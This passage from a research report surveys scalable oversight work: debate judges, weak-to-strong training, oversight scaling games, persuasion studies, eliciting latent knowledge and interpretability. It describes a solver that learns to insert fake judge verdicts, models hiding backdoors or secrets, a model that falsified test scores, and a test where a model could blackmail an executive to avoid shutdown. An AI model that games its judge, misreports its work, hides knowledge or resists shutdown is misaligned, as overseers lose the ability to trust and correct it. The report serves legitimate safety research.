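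Results varied widely among AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without debate, so it had little room to improve their accuracy.

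Carro and colleagues also instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, to make the comparison with people closer. When the judges had a false belief, debate lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge that keeps its false belief may be unable to follow the argument against it, or may just be obeying the instruction.

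Panels of AI judges are relevant to plans for large groups of AIs to check one another. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three had started with the right answer. Copies in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion helped when the panel had seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Redwood Research had worried that thousands of copies of one AI might form an echo chamber, and this small experiment gives that worry some support.

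### Training against a weaker judge

An AI might learn a particular judge's weaknesses during training. Only one of the experiments so far trained its debaters, and in the others the AIs had no chance to do this. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver began slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

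When the judge alone decided the reward, the solver's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that were written to look like the judge's own verdict. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge also began accepting more claims without checking them, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

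In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each problem, and the two sides shared the reward. If six votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Accuracy now reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge went on telling right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

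(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

It matters more that accuracy didn't decline than that it rose by two points, because developers use an AI judge mainly when they have no answer key, and then they can't see when accuracy starts to fall. Two simpler remedies, asking the judge to compare pairs of solutions and making the solver number its steps, did worse than the judge alone.

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weaker judge was fooled sooner, but adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, restored most of the solver's lost accuracy. The debaters did not become more honest. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. The solver still learned to get the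 right answers, so such training can improve a solver's answers without making the debaters' arguments trustworthy.

Debate worked only because the researchers limited the critic's argument to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach the debaters to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. They report that Wells et al. (2026), who ran a similar experiment, also found that the solver improved while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed partly because Wells et al. used easier problems, which left their model little to learn.

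### Spotting a flaw and explaining it

A critic is useful to an overseer only if it can explain what it knows. Saunders et al. (2022) drew attention to the gap between spotting a flaw and explaining it. According to Elasky and colleagues, early work found that critiques written by models helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve depends on which of these effects grows faster.

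Kenton and colleagues tested a related gap by training the critic in two ways, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it made slow progress when it had to convince the weaker judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge was hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from.

This is a problem for informed oversight, since a critic may recognise that two requests will reuse a secret key and still fail to persuade the overseer. The experiment used mathematics, where a critic with a correct objection can usually point to a specific line. If persuading a judge of the truth is slow there, it is likely to be harder on questions that no single line can settle.

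### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope that the student will outperform its teacher. The strong model doesn't have to persuade an overseer. Burns et al. (2023) showed that the student can outperform its teacher, presumably because a capable student already has much of the relevant knowledge and needs only a rough indication of the task. Researchers take the performance gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers, and measure success by the share of that gap the student closes.

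*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the method to texts that differ from those the weak model learned from. In one test, the teacher classified 68.2% of the texts correctly, the student 68.6%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 72.2%. The student therefore closed only about 11% of the gap between its teacher and the strong model trained on correct answers. With another pair of models, the student closed 30% of the gap. The best method used three weak teachers and closed 75% and 86% of the gap. One alternative left the student worse than its teacher.

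These differences amount to four or five points of accuracy on a fairly easy task. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a clearer failure, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. Burns et al. also warned that a student may copy its teacher's mistakes if they are easy to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats this warning for AI agents and adds that misaligned aims could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

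If a teacher always approves tidy code reviews, its student can easily learn the same mistake, because learning to favor tidy reviews is the best way to predict the teacher's verdicts. A developer with an answer key would notice this, but developers who actually need weak-to-strong training don't have one. They therefore can't easily tell whether a student has surpassed its teacher or only learned the teacher's preferences.

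### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare a few fixed pairs of models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chance of success changes with the capability gap between it and the AI it oversees. They had many models play games in which a "guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini".

They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model received one rating as a guard and another as a Houdini, based on how often it won against the others. If the guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

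p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a chance of one half. A guard who is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven.

The researchers measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As general ability increased, they expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the other games, they looked at whether extra general ability helped the guard or the Houdini more.

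In the party game Mafia, where five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, greater ability helped both sides but helped the villagers more. In debate, where the judge was the guard, better judges were harder to fool on one set of questions, but better debaters were no more successful at fooling them. Another set showed little change for either. In a war game about an AI trying to escape from a company, greater ability helped the guards but not the escaping AI.

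The fourth game is closest to the encryption library. The Houdini adds a backdoor to a computer program, which must still pass its ordinary tests, and the guard inspects the code. Extra ability helped the Houdini far more than the guard. Stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but they did not hide their backdoors any better.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the guard's chances of winning when the most capable Houdini was 400 points ahead in general ability: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the war game. The debate figure is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas a guard who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

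These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours the guard. In one of their examples, the final Houdini is 500 points more able than the first guard, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. A guard facing an equally able Houdini has a 200-point advantage. Against the final Houdini it is therefore 300 points behind, and its chance of winning is

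1 / (1 + 10^(300/400)) ≈ 15%

With two steps, each opponent is only 250 points more able than its guard, so each guard is 50 points behind and has a 43% chance. Both must win, and the chance of that is

0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 18%

A third step lowers the overall chance of success to 16%, because the better odds at each step no longer make up for having one more step that can fail. Two steps are best here, but the chain still fails more than four times in five.

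The chain succeeds more often if the guard begins with a larger advantage. With an advantage of 600 points instead of 200, a single step succeeds 64% of the time and a chain of three steps 79%. Even then, a company that went through the process three times would have slightly less than an even chance of succeeding every time. If the guard has no advantage over an equally able opponent, adding steps makes failure more likely.

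In Mafia, debate and the war game, guards gained skill faster than Houdinis did, so later steps in a chain would be safer than earlier ones. Redwood Research's Basin of Good Deference, in which each generation of AIs handles the next more safely, requires a similar pattern. In the backdoor game, Houdinis gained skill faster, so later steps would be less safe.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and used the formula to calculate the results for chains. They assumed that success at one step doesn't depend on what happened at another, but a guard that wrongly approved a hostile model would then rely on that model to check the next. The Houdinis were also models from 2025 or earlier that played the villain because they were told to. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's systems. The method is more useful, because developers could apply it to a real review process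 to find out whether better models make the reviewer's job easier or harder.

### How far an AI can move people

All the tasks above have known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges. A persuasive AI has the most room to influence the verdict on questions without known answers, which include an overseer's hardest ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

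The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for them and could win cash prizes. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with a conversation about something else. The AIs moved people 4.6 points further. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

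The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across people and AIs, the number of claims was a better predictor of how much listeners changed their views than the number of accurate claims.

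Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. The accuracy of a persuader's claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". An engineer reading a long case for a ten-year design could likewise find each claim plausible and take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

An AI also persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than they gave after an unrelated conversation, while professional fundraisers added about 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A company might commit to a design within days of reading the AI's advice, so the fading would come too late to help.

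These conversations differ from oversight in ways that probably made people easier to persuade. The participants were not trying to find the right answer, and nobody paid them to catch mistakes. No second AI argued the other side, so in that respect the study resembles consultancy more than debate. A critic could point out false claims, but it could also overwhelm the overseer with its own, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early trials did to the AI judge. In both studies, limiting the length of messages reduced the influence of whoever wrote the most, but the limit would also exclude a sound objection that takes more than 150 words to explain.

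## Whether an AI's knowledge can be read out of it

An overseer who can't out-reason an AI might still be able to find out what it knows. If an AI reviewer has worked out that an encryption library can reuse a secret key, the engineers only need a truthful answer to the question "Is this library safe?" They don't have to repeat the AI's reasoning or judge a debate about it. But the AI's ordinary answers may not be truthful, because training rewards answers that people approve of. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but may not reveal in its answers.

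### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a building that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and many locks, doors and other devices, which an AI operates because the owner doesn't know how to combine them against a skilled thief. The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage has the highest predicted rating.

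Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let him swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look equally good. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own AI.

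The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. If a picture is covering the lens, the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left with the real one, so the predictor's calculations must represent the picture somewhere. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room and the reporter answers "No", she can reject the plan without knowing how the theft works.

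### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They could have a weak AI run the vault, so that any interference with the camera would be clumsy enough for them to notice. They would reward the reporter for correct answers and hope that it would keep answering truthfully about a stronger AI's plans. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and the reporter's most natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

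However, at least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The other is the human simulator, which looks only at the actions and the footage and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

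Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after fooling the camera | It is there | No | Yes |

The training questions come from the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so both get the same score. Adding cases from the third row would favor the simulator, because people would label them "Yes" and the simulator would give the same answer. Ordinary labelling mistakes also favor the simulator. If people answer 10,000 training questions and get 20 of them wrong, a translator that is always right scores 9,980, while a simulator that copies their mistakes scores 10,000.

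Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can describe a possible case, however unlikely, in which the reporter would give a plainly false answer despite knowing better. Their counterexamples therefore show only that no known argument rules out ordinary training producing a human simulator, not that it would produce one. This is still a serious problem for the owner, because she could not tell from the answers she can check which kind of reporter she had.

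### Better answers to train on

One remedy is to give people AI helpers so that they can label harder cases correctly. With enough help, they might recognise tampering that an unaided person would miss. A reporter that simulated unaided people would get those cases wrong and score worse than the translator. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that methods such as debate and amplification would produce honest, capable helpers.

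Even so, they found a counterexample, which concerns the amount of computation that learning takes. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions. People and their helpers learn by proposing explanations and testing them, which is not guaranteed to uncover the same facts with the same amount of computation. For example, AlphaFold is an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a more powerful AlphaFold.

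Suppose the predictor has learned an obscure fact about transistors that lets a thief corrupt the camera's memory, and the helpers can't discover this fact within the developer's budget. A reporter that simulates people with helpers will then pass every test those people can devise, but will still report that the diamond is safe when the thief uses the trick.

A developer with an unlimited budget could keep spending until the helpers caught up. Christiano and colleagues set a limit because they wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. They feared that if the safe method needed much more, someone would build the unsafe system anyway.

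### Making the truth quicker to compute

Developers could instead keep the training questions as they are and penalise a reporter for all the computation its answer depends on, including the predictor's. This is meant to penalise the human simulator more than the translator, because the simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs only the diamond's position, which the predictor computes earlier.

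Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at noon, and the screen tears at one o'clock. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor's calculations reach noon, but the simulator has to wait until they reach one o'clock, because a person watching would not notice the theft until the screen tears.

The counterexample reverses the order of events. The thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will take the real one only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter could save computation by answering "Yes" as soon as it established either that the diamond would be safe or that people would think so. If this shortcut ever saved time during training, the penalty would favour the dishonest reporter.

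Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across many similar cases. A reporter would look suspicious if it described tampering whenever people could see it, but never in nearly identical cases where they couldn't. A dishonest reporter would therefore have to keep its answers consistent, which might take more computation than telling the truth, though they could not show that it always would. Still, they did not think they were stuck. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

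### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's programme has since changed a good deal. Its latest overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives one member's view. The Center now aims to estimate from a model's internal structure how often the model would cause a catastrophe, such as a coup, and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding rare disasters. If a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in ten million, a test on a million random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would pass any number of tests. The Center therefore wants estimates that never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

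The overview illustrates the difference with a question about numbers. Give each number up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. What is the average score? Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Someone who relies on sampling would assume that the rest follow the same pattern:

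40 / 1,000 = 0.04

The Center's approach starts from a reason to expect even and odd to balance, so it counts every unchecked number as zero:

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

This could be badly wrong if some hidden pattern linked the numbers. The Center provisionally assumes that any such failure has a structural cause, which someone could find and give to the estimator as "advice".

For one simple type of neural network with random weights, the Center already has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Its work on trained networks is much less advanced, and a model's dangerous abilities come from what training adds. According to the overview, the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".

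The Center hopes to find the structure by watching the model train. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code for any realistic amount of time reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's weights could be scrambled like that, inspecting the finished model might be hopeless. Hubinger had already warned in his 2019 essay that a transparent finished model might not be enough unless its training was transparent too.

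During training, however, the estimator could take in each new fact as the model learns it. Suppose the model discovers that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. The estimated chance of catastrophe should then reflect this, even if no person knows it. According to the Alignment Research Center overview, this could produce an "epistemically competitive" overseer, though this is a hope rather than a result. As elsewhere in this report, the phrase means that the overseer would know what the model knows.

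Other parts of the programme are also unsolved. An estimator has to account for the inputs a model will receive in use, which developers know only from examples. The overview describes this as a set of well-defined technical questions that the Center has not yet had time to work on. Someone also has to define which outcomes count as good, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the programme.

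Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea that applies most directly to the vault, would flag outputs that look good for unusual reasons. Footage normally shows a diamond because the diamond is in the room, and a detector would flag cases where something else had produced the same picture. Nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the Center has mostly put the idea aside while it studies why models perform well. After several years of work, the Center still has no method that would protect the diamond.

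### Models trained to keep a secret

Other researchers are trying to recover hidden knowledge from existing models. The simplest way is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less reliable for monitoring. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work even when a model does not reveal what it knows. To test a method, they need a model whose hidden knowledge they already know.

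Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

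They first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked the third model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. Models without the special training did little or no better than chance, while the trained models did about as well as models given the secret in their prompt.

The researchers then told a smaller, weaker model, acting as auditor, what kind of secret to look for and had it guess the secret from each method's output. The most successful methods needed no access to the model's internal activity. In one, the researchers had the model continue a reply that began "My secret is:". In another, they had it write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor identified the coded instruction, for which it had five guesses, more than 90% of the time. It was also right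 more than 90% of the time about the user's gender, where a blind guess would be right half the time. The methods worked much less well for the secret word, though the results improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

Tools that read a model's internal activity also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its knowledge of the secret, so the tools may find nothing at that moment. As a check, Cywiński and colleagues applied the tools to the original models, which had no secret. Those readings did not help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information had therefore come from what the models learned in training.

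Results like these can easily overstate how well the internal tools work. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and the secret word left such strong traces that the tools looked unrealistically effective. The secrets were also simple, and a persistent questioner might have uncovered them through ordinary conversation.

The vault is a harder problem because nobody knows the secret in advance. If a model is given the sentence "The diamond is" to complete, its completion may reflect its own assessment or the words a person would most likely write, and the owner has no correct answers to check it against.

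### Turning internal activity into words

It is stronger evidence if researchers can change the recovered content and the model's behaviour changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens identifies a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. It does so by averaging the effect of small changes over a thousand texts:

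J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the model's activity at some middle stage of its processing, and h_final is its activity just before it chooses a word. J describes how a small change in h would, on average, change h_final. The researchers can then use J to list the words that h most disposes the model to say. Averaging over many texts separates this general disposition from what happens to follow in one text.

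In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readings, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 54% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

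The pattern for "ant" might have worked only because it already contained a trace of the number 6. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same stage of processing. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number.

Gurnee and colleagues also used another method to build a fuller representation of each hidden concept, which they split into two parts. The part made up of patterns the lens can read accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer on 28%, or on 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed. For questions like these, the answer therefore depends mostly on a small, readable share of the activity.

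But a word can appear in the readings without affecting what the model does. When the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French", it identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the readings for that task too.

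A model can also use information that never appears in the readings. One model continued a text with lines of about the right width, but numbers appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked about the width. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this kind of processing to the way people control their breathing and posture without noticing.

This is a serious limit for an overseer. The AI that has learned to associate backdoors with an odd way of naming variables may use the association just as automatically, and the lens might then show nothing. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say that misaligned behaviour might bypass the readable patterns if the model has practised it enough.

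In the cases examined, the lens often revealed something that the model's output did not. The readings included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to please flawed reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. When a third model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on, "manipulation" appeared in the readings as the model typed the false figures.

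The researchers also placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented situation in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before it had written anything, words such as "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional" appeared. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for words related to testing and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it internally recognised that the situation was artificial, though it still refused in most runs after the patterns were removed.

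The lens mostly finds single words rather than claims that could be true or false, so someone has to work out what the words refer to. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to have meant that the situation was invented. The same word appeared when another model read false search results, and again when a model made up a software bug after failing to find one. If "fake" appeared while an AI was planning for the vault, the owner would want to know whether it referred to the diamond, the footage or her question.

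Unlike the secret-keeping experiments, the swap tests show that the recovered content affects what the model does. But the researchers chose questions whose intermediate steps, such as the spider, they already knew. They have not shown that the lens works on ideas for which people have no word, which would be the hardest ideas for a direct translator to convey.

### Answers that people could not understand

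Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that people would be safe even if a truthful reporter's full explanation was beyond anyone's understanding. They wanted truthful answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. The owner can ask whether the diamond is in the room and act on a "No" without understanding transistors.

Some of their examples show how little explanation they would accept from a reporter. In these, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. If Alice asks him for a random number and he says 7, the reporter may put the answer down to chance, because people have no better account of such choices. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine supplies the answer "Paris", the reporter must not say that Bob remembered it from school, because people know what remembering is and Bob didn't do it.

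They treat mistaken theories in a similar way. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill from a virus that spread at a party, the reporter may say that miasma was present, since that is people's name for whatever causes such outbreaks. It should not say so if someone poisoned the guests. These answers would help people distinguish an outbreak from a poisoning, but would not lead them to look for a virus.

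A company that refuses whatever the reporter warns about may also reject useful libraries, because it can't easily repair a flaw it doesn't understand or judge whether the flaw matters. And since the engineers could not check the reporter's answer, they would be deferring to it on a narrow question of fact. This is less risky than leaving the whole decision to an AI, but they would need strong grounds for believing that the reporter was a direct translator.

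For decisions with distant effects, Christiano and colleagues suggest that people judge only what they can understand now. A person could ask what would happen to her over the next day under each plan, and choose the future version of herself she would most trust to judge what comes later. That version would do the same, and after many steps her successors might be wise enough to settle questions that she can't. Small errors could add up, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk as they grow and change without AI.

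The approach is most useful when a plan leaves later choices open. A company that commits to a ten-year design gives up many of those choices on the first day, so its engineers can't leave the question to their successors. They could ask a truthful reporter whether the AI expects the design to last, but the reporter can pass on only what the AI has concluded. If the AI has misjudged how customers will behave in eight years, even an honest report will repeat the mistake.
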